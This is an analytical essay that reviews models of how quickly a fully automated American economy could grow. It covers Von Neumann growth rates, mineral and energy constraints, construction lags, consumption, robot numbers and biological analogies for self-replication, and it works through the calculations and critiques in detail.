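Whatever an industry produces has a limited number of uses. Other industries use it up, it replaces worn-out capital, it becomes new capital, households consume it, or foreigners buy it. To find the fastest possible growth, Binder sets consumption and exports to zero. The balance is then

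*x* = *Ax* + *Dx* + *B* (d*x*/d*t*),

where *x* lists the yearly output of each industry. The other three symbols are tables of numbers:

- *A* gives the dollars of each good that an industry uses up per dollar of its own output.
- *D* gives the dollars of each good it needs per dollar of output to replace worn-out capital.
- *B* gives the dollars of each good it must hold as buildings and equipment to produce a dollar of output a year.

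If every industry grows at the same rate *g*, the equation becomes

*x* = (*A* + *D* + *gB*) *x*.

Only one value of *g* allows this to balance with every industry producing something. This value is called the Von Neumann growth rate, after the mathematician John von Neumann, who worked out how to calculate it. The economy cannot sustain faster growth, because its industries would need more new capital than they produce. The solution also determines the relative size of each industry.

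### An example with two industries

Suppose an economy makes only machines and materials:

- Making $1 of machines a year uses up 40 cents of materials and requires $1 of installed machines.
- Making $1 of materials a year uses up 20 cents of materials and requires $1.50 of installed machines.
- A tenth of all machines wear out each year.

If the economy makes $100 of machines a year, the machine makers need $40 of materials. The materials industry has to produce $50, because it uses up $10 itself. The installed machines are then worth

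100 × 1 + 50 × 1.5 = $175.

Replacing worn-out machines takes $17.50 of the year's $100, which leaves $82.50 for expansion. The growth rate is

*g* = 82.5 / 175 ≈ 0.47 a year,

and the economy doubles in 0.693/0.47 ≈ 1.5 years.

The example also shows why Davidson and Hadshar's division comes close. Value added is output minus purchased materials, or $60 for the machine makers and $40 for the materials industry. Dividing the total of $100 by $175 and subtracting 10% for wear gives 0.47 again. The same calculation for the machine makers alone gives 60/100 − 0.10 = 0.50, which is slightly too fast because it ignores their suppliers, who need more machines per dollar of value added. The size of the error in the result for American manufacturing depends on how much capital its suppliers need.

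### How fast an automated American economy could grow

The same machines produce more if they run longer, so the answer depends on working hours. Binder mostly uses what the Census Bureau calls emergency production. Every plant runs around the clock, as in wartime, but still stops for maintenance, tool changes and cooling. The table compares this with current hours and with machines that never stop. Each row keeps the assumptions above it.

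| Assumption added | Growth a year, current hours | Growth a year, emergency | Doubling time, emergency | Growth a year, no stops |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Free labour | 0.61 | 0.85 | 10 months | 1.38 |
| Robots and computing at their estimated cost | 0.56 | 0.79 | 11 months | 1.26 |
| Mining and fossil fuels need twice the capital | 0.51 | 0.70 | 1 year | 1.20 |
| Delays in building and delivery | 0.45 | 0.59 | 1.2 years | 0.95 |
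| Part of output goes to consumption | 0.23 | 0.32 | 2.2 years | 0.57 |

Longer hours affect growth more than the price of robots does, raising it from 0.61 to 0.85. This increase roughly offsets the combined effect of the next three rows. The calculation assumes that equipment wears out at the same yearly rate however hard it runs. If wear rose in proportion to output, growth at emergency hours would be only about 0.025 lower.

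*The AI Industrial Explosion* lists several earlier estimates in the same range that also assume full automation. The oldest comes from a growth model that the economist Robin Hanson published in 2001.

Producing robots and computing slows growth only slightly because they make up a small share of output. At the maximum growth rate, robot manufacturing accounts for 1.4% of output and data centres for 0.5%. Construction's share rises from 4.7% today to 19.5%, and machinery's from 1.1% to 17.1%.

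If robots cost ten times as much and needed ten times as much computing, growth at emergency hours would fall from 0.79 to 0.46, and doubling would take 1.5 years instead of 11 months. Binder later wrote that such an increase would not affect growth significantly. That is too strong, because growth would fall by two-fifths, though it could still be very fast. The tenfold case also covers only part of the uncertainty about computing. The range for the computing needed to match a human brain spans four orders of magnitude, so if it is symmetrical, its top is a hundred times the central estimate. Binder accepts that a thousandfold increase could slow growth a great deal, but expects falling computing costs to shorten any such slowdown.

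A reader of *The AI Industrial Explosion* suspected that advanced chips would be the main obstacle, because chipmaking is complex and has long lead times. Binder replied that chips are too small a part of the required capital, and that an economy can allow for long lead times by building more plants in advance. He conceded that his tables might not show a chip shortage within a larger industry. His reply is convincing for an economy that has already built up its chip industry, but weaker for the years before that, when money cannot immediately buy more of the most specialised equipment.

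### Ores, oil and electricity

Growth uses up the best mineral deposits first. In the two-industry example, if poorer deposits raised the machines needed per dollar of materials output from $1.50 to $3, the installed machines would be worth $250 and growth would fall from 0.47 to 100/250 − 0.10 = 0.30. The American economy is less sensitive to metal mining, because mining metal is a much smaller part of it than making materials is of the example.

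Copper is the bulk metal that depletion affects most. Ore averaged about 2% copper in 1900 and averages about 0.5% now. Because half the grade means twice the rock, Binder assumes that the capital needed per tonne rises in inverse proportion to the grade:

capital multiplier = 0.5% / new grade.

Nearly all the copper ever mined is still in use, so doubling the world's buildings and equipment would take about as much copper as people have ever mined. The ore grade would then fall to about 0.37%, and the multiplier would be 1.4. For an economy ten times today's size, the grade would be about 0.15% and the multiplier 3.3.

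Below a concentration of somewhere around 0.1%, copper no longer forms separate mineral grains, and extracting it could take 100 to 1,000 times as much energy. Aluminium could replace copper in most electrical uses before ore grades fall that low. An aluminium conductor needs about 1.6 times the cross-section of a copper one to carry the same current, but it weighs half as much.

A more specific problem for robots is dysprosium, a rare-earth metal that helps magnets work at high temperatures. It occurs mixed with other rare earths, so a mine has to process 50 to 100 tonnes of material for each tonne of dysprosium. Binder estimates that an economy ten times as large would need about seven times as much capital per tonne of dysprosium. Ferrite magnets contain no rare earths, but they store only about a tenth as much energy as rare-earth magnets of the same size.

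Even so, he finds that higher prices for all metals combined would lower growth by only about 0.02 a year. Iron is plentiful and makes up much of the material that a fast-growing economy uses to build.

Oil is a more serious constraint. The world has extracted about 1.6 trillion barrels, and about 1.5 trillion recoverable barrels remain. Binder estimates that roughly 500 billion of the extracted barrels went into building today's capital. Doubling the economy would take 700 billion to 1 trillion barrels, including the oil burned while it grows. Growing it fivefold would take at least 2.5 trillion, more than is left. A reader pointed out that companies already turn coal and gas into oil commercially. Expanding that production would also take capital, though, and burning that much fossil fuel would do great damage to the climate.

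Replacing fossil fuels slows growth more than any shortage of metal does. The rates below are for emergency hours, before construction delays and consumption.

| Energy supply | Growth a year | Doubling time |
|---|---|---|
| Fossil fuels at today's costs | 0.79 | 11 months |
| Oil and gas needing five times the capital | 0.58 | 1.2 years |
| Nuclear, 2030 costs | 0.50 | 1.4 years |
| Solar with four hours of batteries, 2030 costs | 0.45 | 1.5 years |
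| Solar with four hours of batteries, 2023 costs | 0.37 | 1.9 years |

Another reader objected that four hours of batteries would not keep factories running through the night, and Binder agreed. The solar figures are therefore too high for an economy that relies on solar power around the clock.

This makes his main result look optimistic for a clean economy. The 0.70 in the earlier table is meant to cover poorer ores and the switch to renewable energy, but both clean options are well below it even before accounting for construction delays. If those delays slowed the 2030 solar economy in the same proportion, its growth rate would be about 0.38 and its doubling time about 1.8 years. In his later article, Binder says that electrification would bring the doubling time closer to two years than one.

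### Construction lags

A half-built factory ties up steel and machinery without producing anything. At an ordinary interest rate of 5%, a two-year delay adds about 10% to the factory's cost. In an economy that could double in ten months, the capital tied up during the same delay could have more than doubled.

For an economy with a single kind of capital, the effect follows from a short formula. Suppose capital *K* produces new capital at rate *r*, but each unit takes a time *L* to enter service. Then

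d*K*/d*t* = *r* *K*(*t* − *L*).

If capital grows at a steady rate *g*, the amount at work when today's additions were ordered was smaller by a factor of *e*<sup>−*gL*</sup>. The growth rate therefore satisfies

*g* = *r* *e*<sup>−*gL*</sup>.

Since *g* appears on both sides, the equation is easiest to solve by repeated guessing. With *r* = 0.8 and a lag of half a year, a first guess of 0.8 gives 0.8 × *e*<sup>−0.4</sup> ≈ 0.54. Putting 0.54 back in gives 0.61, then 0.59, and the result settles at about 0.59. The lag therefore raises the doubling time from 10 months to 14.

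| Lag | Growth a year if *r* = 0.8 | Growth a year if *r* = 1.6 |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.80 | 1.60 |
| 3 months | 0.68 | 1.19 |
| 6 months | 0.59 | 0.98 |
| 1 year | 0.49 | 0.75 |
| 2 years | 0.38 | 0.54 |

Lags matter more as the economy becomes more productive. Doubling *r* doubles growth when there is no lag, but raises it by only about 40% when the lag is two years. An economy with excellent robots and slow construction would gain more from faster construction than from better robots.

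The lag *L* is shorter than a factory's construction time. Builders use the first materials at the start and install the last ones just before the factory opens, so the average wait between using materials and opening the factory is about half the construction time. In the main results, Binder assumes a lag of six months for buildings, which fits a factory that takes a year to build, and one month for equipment. He thinks round-the-clock robot crews could finish a factory in three to six months.

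His model is less sensitive to slow construction than the one-line formula, because buildings are only about half of the capital. Even if the average lag were two years for buildings and about five weeks for equipment, the economy would grow at a rate of 0.48 per year and double in 1.4 years. Construction delays alone therefore cannot stretch a doubling time of one year to decades.

### How much people would consume

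The estimates so far assume that people consume nothing from the automated economy. Binder relaxes this with a standard economic model in which a planner weighs consumption now against consumption later:

growth = (*λ* − *ρ*) / *θ*.

Here *λ* is the maximum growth rate. *ρ* measures impatience, including the risk that a catastrophe destroys the investment, and *θ* measures how quickly extra consumption loses value as people grow richer. Binder's results fit *ρ* = 0.1 and *θ* = 1.5, which lower the growth rate from a maximum of 0.59 to about 0.32. Published estimates of *θ* range from about 1 to 2, which gives doubling times of 1.4 to 2.8 years.

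People currently save much less than this model implies. They consume about four-fifths of what the economy produces, and most of the rest replaces worn-out capital. If owners of an automated economy behaved in the same way and capital wore out at 8% a year, growth would be roughly

0.2 × (0.59 + 0.08) − 0.08 ≈ 0.05 a year,

and doubling would take about 13 years. So the result depends on people or companies reinvesting far more than they do now.

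Binder expects that an automated economy would reinvest heavily. Extra factories are of little use today because nobody is available to staff them, but an automated economy could make its own workers, so returns on investment would be very high. Competition would add pressure to reinvest. If two equal countries could both grow at a rate of 0.8 a year, and one reinvested everything while the other reinvested half, the first would have about twice as much industry as the second after two years.

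A reader of *The AI Industrial Explosion* asked who would want all this output, since nobody buys a car every other day. Others replied that arms races and projects to remake the world have no natural limit, but the reader found those scenarios too specific to describe normal economic growth. Ordinary demand would probably be enough for the first few doublings. Binder estimates that giving everyone the living standard of a wealthy American would take more than ten times today's physical output. Rapid growth beyond that point would need another source of demand.

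### Older methods and shorter-lived equipment

The calculations above assume that production methods stay as they were in 2017. Binder considers this conservative, because companies chose those methods for human workers earning human wages. Later in his series, he lets production methods change, but only to ones that industry uses now or has used before. He then estimates a growth rate between 1 and 2 a year, or a doubling time of four to eight months.

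Some savings come from removing what exists only for people, such as offices, drivers' cabs and payroll departments. AI management could also help average factories perform more like the best ones. Neither change requires machines to work differently than they do now.

Equipment could also be cheaper and less durable. If a piece of capital costs *κ* and wears out at rate *δ*, using it for a year costs about

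*κ* (*g* + *δ*),

where *g* is the return available elsewhere. Compare a building that costs $100 and wears out at 3% a year with one that costs $80 and wears out at 10%. When other investments return 5%, the durable building costs $8 a year and the flimsy one $12. When the economy grows at 0.8 a year, the durable one costs $83 and the flimsy one $72. Fast growth thus favours flimsy buildings, because capital tied up in durability could be producing more capital.

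Older factories used less machinery and more workers per tonne of output. Over the past 70 years, companies replaced expensive workers with machines, which raised output per worker but also increased the capital needed per unit of output. As a result, the growth rate that the American economy could have reached with free labour has more than halved since 1947. Cheap robot workers would make the older methods attractive again.

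To measure the benefit, Binder uses an optimiser to choose the cheapest method for each of 97 comparable goods from the 1947, 1963, 1972, 1987 and 2017 tables. The results assume emergency hours, priced robots and computing, fast construction and full reinvestment.

| Change to production methods | Growth a year | Doubling time |
|---|---|---|
| Removing what exists only for people | 0.88 | 9 months |
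| The same, plus older methods for goods that can be compared by weight or energy | 1.12 | 7 months |
| Modern methods with better management, less durable equipment and more robot labour | 1.28–1.41 | About 6 months |
| Older methods for all 97 goods, with better management and less durable equipment | 1.69–1.84 | 4.5–5 months |

The first two rows have the best evidence. The higher rates depend partly on how much material engineers could remove from each kind of equipment. For the upper ends of those ranges, Binder uses component-by-component estimates from the AI model Claude, which are not backed by measurements. It is also hard to compare older machinery with newer, because a machine tool from 1987 is a different product from one made in 2017.

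Binder did not recalculate resource depletion for the new methods. The maximum growth rates of 1 to 2 a year are also based on full reinvestment. With the same saving behaviour as before, they fall to about 0.6 to 1.3 a year, and the economy doubles in 7 to 14 months.

### Testing the assumptions

The American result is typical of rich countries. Binder repeated the free-labour calculation for 18 of them, using coarser tables. Excluding Britain and Ireland, whose data have known faults, growth at current hours ranges from 0.39 a year in Germany to 0.68 in France and averages 0.54. The American figure is also 0.54 with these tables, compared with 0.61 with the detailed ones. Binder could not find reliable figures for China, but guesses that it would grow somewhat faster because its industry uses more labour.

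Treating the economy as closed is harmless in an estimate for the whole world, which has no external trade, but it can mislead for a single country. In the model, the United States can make everything it now imports, using American methods and without first building the industries it lacks. In reality, a country that lost access to Chinese magnets would have difficulty replacing them.

Holding production methods fixed causes errors in both directions. It leaves out the savings that come with experience and larger volumes. It also means treating the next dollar of machinery as if it took the same inputs as the average dollar did in 2017, even when the machinery industry has to grow many times larger.

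A table with 398 industries is detailed by the standards of economics, but it is too coarse to list components such as robot reducers separately. The model groups them into a broad machinery industry with many products that are easier to make. The table therefore cannot show the limit of 500,000 humanoids a year that Denain and Rivière derived from reducer supply. That limit is compatible with the model's long-run growth rate, because reducer production can grow along with everything else, but such shortages along the way would not show up in the model.

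It also assumes perfect coordination. Every industry grows at the same rate, and no machine waits for a missing part. In the two-industry example, if mistakes wasted a tenth of the new machines each year, growth would fall from 0.47 to

(90 − 17.5) / 175 ≈ 0.41.

If they wasted half, it would fall to 0.19 and doubling would take almost four years. Ordinary planning errors therefore cause delays of months, while failures on the scale of the wartime rubber programme could cause delays of years.

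Since the Von Neumann rate is a maximum, the actual rate could be far lower. Vasco Grilo makes this point in a note on a podcast with Binder, *How Fast Is Post-AGI Growth?* (Moorhouse, 2026). He thinks Binder's analyses show that an industrial explosion is possible but give very little evidence of how likely it is. That is fair, but the analyses still have some value because they rule out the claim that factories and mines physically can't reproduce fast enough.

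### Tasks that still need people

Full automation is the most important assumption. Binder argues that economists who predict slow growth are implicitly predicting that full automation will not happen. Some of their objections concern automation, but others concern different causes of growth.

In standard growth models, a larger economy also produces more ideas, which make everything more productive. Epoch AI's *Explosive Growth from AI* explains that automating labour would then accelerate growth, because labour, capital and ideas could all expand with output. It adds that other bottlenecks may also have shaped today's growth rates. The Foundation for American Innovation's *The Limits to Explosive Growth* objects that research productivity is falling sharply, which undermines forecasts that rely on research speeding up further research. This is good reason to doubt endless acceleration,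 but it does not affect Binder's one-year doubling time, which assumes no research.

In *The Great Inflection*, a debate in Asterisk, the economist Matt Clancy notes that the world has had transformative technologies before without explosive growth. These precedents are weaker than they look, because electricity and computers made workers more productive but did not let industry manufacture more workers.

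Tasks that resist automation are a stronger objection. If a factory needs all its tasks done, the slowest one limits its output, however fast the others become. Binder replies that industry could still grow 20-fold with people doing one task in 20. In general, if a share *f* of the work needs people, production can grow by a factor of 1/*f* before it runs out of workers. The table shows how long the economy could keep doubling before it reached this limit, using the doubling times with and without consumption from the main results.

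| Share of work that needs people | Growth before workers run short | Years at 1.2 years per doubling | Years at 2.2 years per doubling |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 5-fold | 3 | 5 |
| 5% | 20-fold | 5 | 10 |
| 1% | 100-fold | 8 | 15 |

How quickly industry can expand depends on the share of work that is automated in mines, power stations, factories and construction. Doctors and babysitters do not limit this expansion, even if nobody ever automates their work. But their services would then become expensive compared with manufactured goods and take up a growing part of spending, so gross domestic product could grow much more slowly than the physical economy. Epoch AI's *The missing half of AI futurism debates* (2026) cites the view that measured growth could even fall under full automation. Binder counts only physical output, so some of his disagreement with growth economists is about what to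 measure.

His reply works well for the first few doublings. To keep growing at the same pace past the limit, the share of work that needs people would have to halve every time the economy doubled, from 5% to 2.5% to 1.25%. Binder thinks people will probably have automated the last tasks by the time the economy has grown twentyfold. If progress on those tasks were slower, it would limit growth. For example, if the human share halved only every five years, the economy would also double only every five years, however quickly its factories could copy themselves.

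## The first years: moving from today's economy to an automated one

A doubling time of about a year applies to an economy that already spends most of its effort on expansion, which today's economy does not. American industry makes plenty of consumer goods and services but little machinery, and machinery would have to rise from about 1% of output to 17% before growth could reach its maximum. In the second part of *The AI Industrial Explosion*, Binder estimates that during this shift, energy output would take about four to five years after full automation to double for the first time, and a little over half as long to double again.

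### Seeding an automated sector

Binder begins with a simple model in which investors build an automated sector alongside the existing economy. The sector starts with nothing. Each year it receives a share *s* of national output *Y*, and it reinvests everything it makes, which on its own would expand its capital *K* at rate *g*:

d*K*/d*t* = *gK* + *sY*.

If the old economy stays the same size, the solution is

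*K* = (*sY*/*g*)(*e*<sup>*gt*</sup> − 1).

Let *k* be the capital needed per unit of yearly output. Total output has doubled once the automated sector produces as much as the old economy, which requires *K* = *kY*. Solving for *t* gives

*t* = (1/*g*) ln(1 + *gk*/*s*).

The United States invests about 13% of its GDP in buildings, equipment and housing, and Binder treats that share as the most the automated sector could receive. At that share, with *g* = 0.6 and *k* = 3, the first doubling takes ln(14.8)/0.6 ≈ 4.5 years. If the sector receives only 0.1% of GDP, the first doubling takes 12.5 years. Binder's own results are about five and twelve years.

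| Growth rate *g* | *s* = 13% | *s* = 1% | *s* = 0.1% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 6.9 years | 15 years | 23 years |
| 0.6 | 4.5 years | 8.7 years | 12.5 years |
| 1.2 | 2.8 years | 4.9 years | 6.8 years |

The investment share matters little because a sector with half the funding only has to double once more to catch up. At *g* = 0.6, that takes 14 months. Cutting the share from 13% to 0.1% halves it about seven times, which adds about eight years. A lower *g* matters more because it slows every doubling.

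In practice 13% is too high, because much of today's investment replaces things that have worn out, and diverting all of it would let existing houses and factories decay. But at 4% the first doubling would still take only 6.4 years.

Even a well-funded automated sector would produce little at first, so anyone who judged the transition by its first two years would badly underestimate it. With funding equal to 13% of GDP, the sector would produce about 6% as much as the old economy after one year, 17% after two, and 72% after four.

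The model's weak point is the assumption that a dollar of investment always buys a dollar's worth of automated factory. If the economy makes few machine tools, a sudden rush of money will mostly raise their price.

### What a planner would build first

*The AI Industrial Explosion* divides the American economy into 71 industries and imagines a planner who decides, at every moment, how much of each industry's capacity to use and how much new capacity to build. No industry can produce more than its buildings and equipment allow. New investment has to come from the output left after industries have used their materials, replaced worn-out capital and supplied consumers. The paper holds consumption, net exports and production methods at today's levels, so living standards stay the same while industry expands.

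The planner's final goal hardly affects what the economy should build for most of the period. Economists call this result the turnpike theorem, because a driver on a long journey does best to head for the motorway first, whatever the destination. A planner who wants as many shoes as possible in ten years should spend most of that time expanding machinery, metals and construction, and switch to shoes near the end.

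Machinery and metal output double within months because they start small. Utilities, mainly electricity, are the slowest of the industries that matter for growth, because they are already a large part of the economy and power stations need a lot of capital. Since everything else needs energy, Binder uses utilities to measure the size of the whole economy. The times below count from full automation and include the cost of robots and computing.

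| Utilities output | Current working hours | Emergency hours |
|---|---|---|
| Twice today's | 4.3 years | 2.4 years |
| Four times | 6.2 years | 3.8 years |
| Eight times | 7.7 years | 4.9 years |

At current operating hours, free robots would shorten the first doubling by only about two months, whereas running plants around the clock would shorten it by almost two years. Some of that gain requires no construction. In the model's data, American utilities run at 73% of capacity, so full use would raise their output by 37%. Power companies keep spare capacity for peak demand, and factories running overnight could use it when demand is low.

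These times assume that a new factory starts work the moment someone pays for it, and that households let industry reinvest nearly all of the growth. Without a limit on saving, the planner invests more than 60% of output by the second year and nearly 90% by the fourth. Binder does not expect any real economy to do this, so he adds construction lags and a ceiling on the share of output that industry can invest. Consumption still cannot fall below today's level.

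| Most that industry can invest | Average lag | First doubling | Second doubling |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% of output | None | 2.6 years | 1.9 years |
| 50% | 6 months | 4.3 years | 2.3 years |
| 50% | 1 year | 5.8 years | 2.6 years |
| 30% | None | 3.8 years | 2.8 years |
| 30% | 6 months | 5.3 years | 3.2 years |
| 30% | 1 year | 6.7 years | Over 3.3 years |

Each extra month of lag delays the first doubling by about three months. That makes sense if the work has to happen in rounds, with machine tools built first, then the equipment for power stations, then the stations themselves. Binder considers an average lag of about four to six months realistic. His model starts with no projects under way, so it slightly overstates the early delays.

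Raising the investment ceiling above about 70% has no effect, because the machinery industry cannot absorb more resources by then. With a ceiling of 20%, close to what Americans invest now, the first doubling can still happen in under six years if there are no lags.

The United States already has about $50 trillion of buildings and equipment, and Forethought expects that converting some of it will speed up the first robot doublings. But when Binder lets his planner demolish existing capital and reuse the components, it saves a few months at most, even if almost nothing is lost in the process. Much of the stock is housing, which is no use for building factories, and people still need most of the rest.

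Both can be right, because they measure different things. Tesla turned a car line into a robot line in less than six months, and more conversions like that would produce the first few million robots sooner. But power stations can't be made by converting unrelated buildings such as shopping centres.

### How many robots that would mean

At emergency hours, the number of robots in the model passes 20 million around the fourth year and reaches hundreds of millions by the eighth. Binder later wrote of robot production reaching "tens of millions of units within a few years", but in the model tens of millions is the number of robots in existence, not the number made each year. With 20 million robots and a doubling time of one year, industry would be making about 14 million a year, plus replacements.

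Binder compares his figures with the 5 to 15 million humanoids a year by 2030 that he takes from the parts-based study, and finds the two paths broadly comparable. His 20 million is a stock of robots, so the study's yearly output has to be converted to a stock before the two can be compared. Output of 10 million a year three years after a demand shock would correspond to a stock of about 7.5 million humanoids. A fourth year would bring the stock to 17.5 million if output levelled off, or 28 million if it kept growing at the same pace. Binder's figure falls between these two totals.

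The two estimates agree less closely than they seem to, because Denain and Rivière estimate what the whole world could make, while Binder's 20 million robots are all in the United States, which accounts for roughly a quarter of world output. If other countries automated at the same speed, the world would have closer to 80 million robots, several times what the parts-based estimate allows. If that estimate is right, robots would be either scarcer than in Binder's model or concentrated in one or two countries.

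The two estimates come from independent data. One rests on factory construction times and the supply of gears and sensors. *The AI Industrial Explosion* works backwards from wages, with a $30,000 robot working nonstop replacing about four employees who each cost $70,000 a year. Binder blends data on machinery, electronics, vehicles and electrical equipment to estimate the inputs needed to build the robot. Both estimates assume that the robots work and that money is plentiful, so neither can confirm those assumptions.

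The robot count is one of the model's less certain results. If each robot replaced only two people, the same factories would need twice as many robots, but the economy would grow almost as fast because robots are such a small part of its cost.

If each robot does the work of four people, 20 million robots would do the work of 80 million people, or about half the American workforce, and 300 million would do the work of 1.2 billion. Robots would then be ubiquitous in the United States by any ordinary standard, eight years after full automation.

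### People working under AI direction

Robots would be rare for the first year or two, so people would have to do most of the building. Binder's fastest results require night shifts from the start, and he does not make fully explicit that people would have to staff them at first. Without extra workers, the results for current working hours are a better guide to the beginning of the transition.

This is the stage in which Forethought expects AI to coach human workers. AI would also use recordings of their work to improve whole factories, and coordinate people on large projects by adjusting plans as conditions changed. Davidson and Hadshar estimate that physical output could rise about tenfold before robots took over. They multiply three factors:

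2 (better workers) × 3 (better-run organisations) × 2 (more manual workers) = 12,

and round the result down to ten.

The factor for better workers comes from studies of output within firms, mostly in manual jobs. A worker three standard deviations above the mean, about one in 740, produced 1.6 times the average in one study and 1.9 times in another. A factor of two assumes that AI advice can bring everyone up to that level or slightly beyond. Advice can prevent mistakes and waiting, but some of the best workers' advantage comes from strength, stamina and manual skill gained through practice.

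The threefold gain from better organisation is the most doubtful. Davidson and Hadshar cite studies in which firms two standard deviations above the mean are 1.7 to 3.7 times as productive as the average firm. They use two standard deviations instead of three because AI could not quickly replace a firm's old equipment. The third part of *The AI Industrial Explosion* gives a much more cautious interpretation of similar evidence. A plant that outperforms 90% of its industry makes about 50% more than the average plant from the same inputs. Management, research, computing and education explain only about a third of the differences in productivity between plants, and the rest reflects location, pricing and measurement errors. Counting only that third of the 50% advantage leaves a gain of about 17%, which would reduce the factor from 3 to about 1.2.

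The last factor assumes that office workers whose jobs AI has taken would move into manual work. Worldwide, roughly 3.5 billion people have jobs. If two billion of them already do physical work, the number of physical workers could rise by at most 75%, even if every doctor and teacher switched too. Rich countries have more office workers to draw on. But if labour earns 60% of income and the stock of machines is fixed, doubling the workforce would multiply output by only 2<sup>0.6</sup> ≈ 1.5. Factories that now stand idle at night could raise output further by adding night shifts.

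Multiplying the cautious values gives 1.6 × 1.2 × 1.5 ≈ 2.9, so a threefold rise is easier to defend than a tenfold one. A threefold rise would still be a bigger change than most economies see in a generation. It would also require about three times as much steel and electricity, unless AI reduced waste, and Binder's planner takes years to double electricity alone.

AI direction would help robot production more by relieving shortages of particular skills. If inexperienced people could wire a factory or set up a gear-cutting machine under instruction, they would remove delays that money alone could not. There would certainly be demand for these workers. Binder expects investors to outbid everyone else for construction workers and machinery, and thinks factories might employ more people during the boom.

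How quickly this could happen depends on whether people accept it. The software could spread in months, but many workers would object to an employer's camera recording everything they do. Davidson and Hadshar acknowledge that people might lose some freedom in exchange for higher productivity. They think pay for physical work might rise, though it would fall again if many former office workers moved into those jobs.

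### Mines that take three years to open

Some projects are slow however many people work on them, and mines are the usual example. One critic of rapid doubling times cites global averages for opening a mine of more than a decade from exploration to a feasibility study, then 1.8 years for planning and permits, and 2.6 years for construction and setting up production. The critic argues that the number of robots cannot double every year if the mines that supply their metal take far longer to open.

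Builders can start many mines at once, so a three-year construction time does not limit growth to one doubling every three years. If the number of robots doubles every year, it rises eightfold in three years, so the industry has to open seven new mines in that time for each one it has now.

The arithmetic in this answer is correct. With construction spending spread evenly over three years, the unfinished mines would tie up about 2.4 times as much capital as the working ones, which is affordable because mining is only about 1% of output. Adding the time for permits weakens the argument. At 4.4 years per mine, about 20 projects would have to be in progress for every working mine. Exploration would also have to be largely finished already, because demand that doubles every year would grow another thousandfold over an extra ten years. The first new mines would therefore have to use known deposits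 that nobody has found profitable to mine.

Starting more projects also adds no supply for the first three years. Until then, industry would have to rely on existing mines, scrap, stockpiles and whatever was already under construction. This may be manageable at the very beginning, when the machinery industry is small and needs little of the world's metal. But Binder only reports results for average lags of up to one year, so they do not show what happens if a few essential materials take three. The critic is right about the start of the boom, but the reply could hold later if investors commit to mines years before they need the metal.

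The critic also asked who would finance so many mines at the high interest rates that human-level AI might cause. The defender answered that companies with such AI would have enormous revenue. High interest rates would not stop a mine with even higher expected returns, but they would make every month of delay more expensive.

### Decisions that no planner would make

Binder's planner knows from the first day that the robots will work and how much of everything the economy will need, but investors would know neither. A company that builds a plant for robot gears loses heavily if buyers turn out to want something else, and machine-tool makers that expanded in past booms have reason to fear the slump that follows. Binder acknowledges that investors may take time to redirect their money but leaves that period out of the analysis.

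The planner also sends the first machine tools to factories that make more machine tools. In a market, they go to the highest bidder, who may be making chips or weapons. High prices would eventually lead toolmakers to expand, but until then many of the tools would go to uses that add less to growth. A plant that makes farm equipment also cannot simply switch to making precision lathes.

Turbines and transformers already have multi-year order backlogs. *The AI Industrial Explosion* excludes these backlogs when it calculates construction lags for long-run growth, because they reflect the number of orders ahead rather than the time needed to build each unit. It also excludes all time spent on regulation. Leaving out the backlogs makes sense for an economy that has had years to expand its turbine factories, but a power company ordering in the first year of the boom would still have to wait or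 pay another buyer for an earlier place in the queue.

Another difficulty is that the model guarantees households today's consumption, but a market does not. Binder himself expects the prices of physical goods to rise at first as robot builders bid for materials and labour. People could then afford less, which is one way an economy can invest half its output when they have not chosen to save half their income. A reader of *The AI Industrial Explosion* adds that high interest rates could ruin people who had lost good jobs to AI and could neither repay nor refinance their debts. Voters facing more expensive cars and mortgages, and seeing little benefit yet, might well demand limits on the boom during its most fragile years.

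Trade could interrupt it too. Policy Gradients' *The Robot Boom Has a Magnet Problem* reports that countries outside China's sphere of influence produce negligible amounts of the heavy rare earths, such as dysprosium, that robot magnets need. The total quantity is less of a concern, since the electric-car industry already uses enough heavy rare earths each year for 26 million humanoids, more than the 14 million or so a year implied by Binder's fourth year. But an American robot maker would need China's permission to buy them and would have to compete with carmakers for the supply.

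Binder's model starts from today's economy, which makes it too slow, because companies will probably have built many more robots, data centres and automated factories by the time AI can do all human work. If that had already doubled the output of machine tools and power equipment, some of the work the model places in the first four years would already be done.

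## Biological and physical limits on how fast machines could copy themselves

With known production methods, Binder's automated economy would take at least four or five months to double. Better technology could shorten that time, though some estimates of how much have far stronger evidence than others.

| Basis of the estimate | Shortest doubling time | Kind of evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Fruit flies and rats | A day to six weeks | Observation of animals, plus conjecture that machines could match them |
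| Robots getting cheaper with experience | Days or hours | Extrapolation of past cost trends |
| Solar power designed for fast copying | About two weeks | Calculation for an untested design, covering energy only |
| Machine shop at a fifth of normal size | Five weeks | Rough calculation, with electronics from outside |
| Molecular machines | Days | Conjecture |

### Flies, rats and algae

Some bacteria double within hours, but Davidson and Hadshar doubt that anything so simple could grow into an industrial economy, so they look for the fastest replicators with brains. At 29°C a fruit fly grows from egg to adult in seven days, and a female can then lay up to 100 eggs a day. If every egg survived, two flies would become about 200 in eight days, doubling every 1.2 days. Rats, their more cautious example, take about six weeks to double in good conditions.

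These animals show that something with muscles, senses and a brain can copy itself that fast, but not that such a replicator could rebuild an industrial economy. A fly can only produce more flies, and it eats food that other organisms have made. Algae need only sunlight and simple nutrients, and the fastest double every couple of hours, but Binder points out that they cannot generate electricity or hold a large rigid shape.

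Davidson and Hadshar concede that nobody can program a fruit fly the way people program chips. They suggest that fast replicators might have an instinct to eventually stop copying themselves and build more complex machines, or might take orders from an AI. This is conjecture, since nobody has designed such a replicator. Epoch AI accepts that fruit flies prove fast replication is possible, but calls the analogy weak evidence about AI.

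In their Forethought note, Davidson and Hadshar treat days or weeks as the shortest time in which machines could copy themselves. A reader objected that evolution need not have found the fastest possible design, just as the cheetah's speed does not set a limit for cars. The objection is right, so we can't infer the limit for machines from how fast animals reproduce.

### Acceleration through experience

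The experience curve that makes robots cheaper would also make their number grow faster. If each robot takes half as much work and material, the same industry can make twice as many, and the growth rate doubles. Davidson and Hadshar expect this to happen after every one to five doublings in the number of robots, a range they infer from other industries. Computer hardware and similar goods needed 1 to 2.5 doublings of production to halve their cost, and some chemicals needed 10.

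Suppose the first doubling takes a year and the doubling time halves after every three doublings.

| Doublings | Time for each | Total time | Number of robots |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1–3 | 12 months | 3 years | 8 times the start |
| 4–6 | 6 months | 4.5 years | 64 times |
| 7–9 | 3 months | 5.25 years | 512 times |
| 10–12 | 6 weeks | 5.6 years | 4,096 times |

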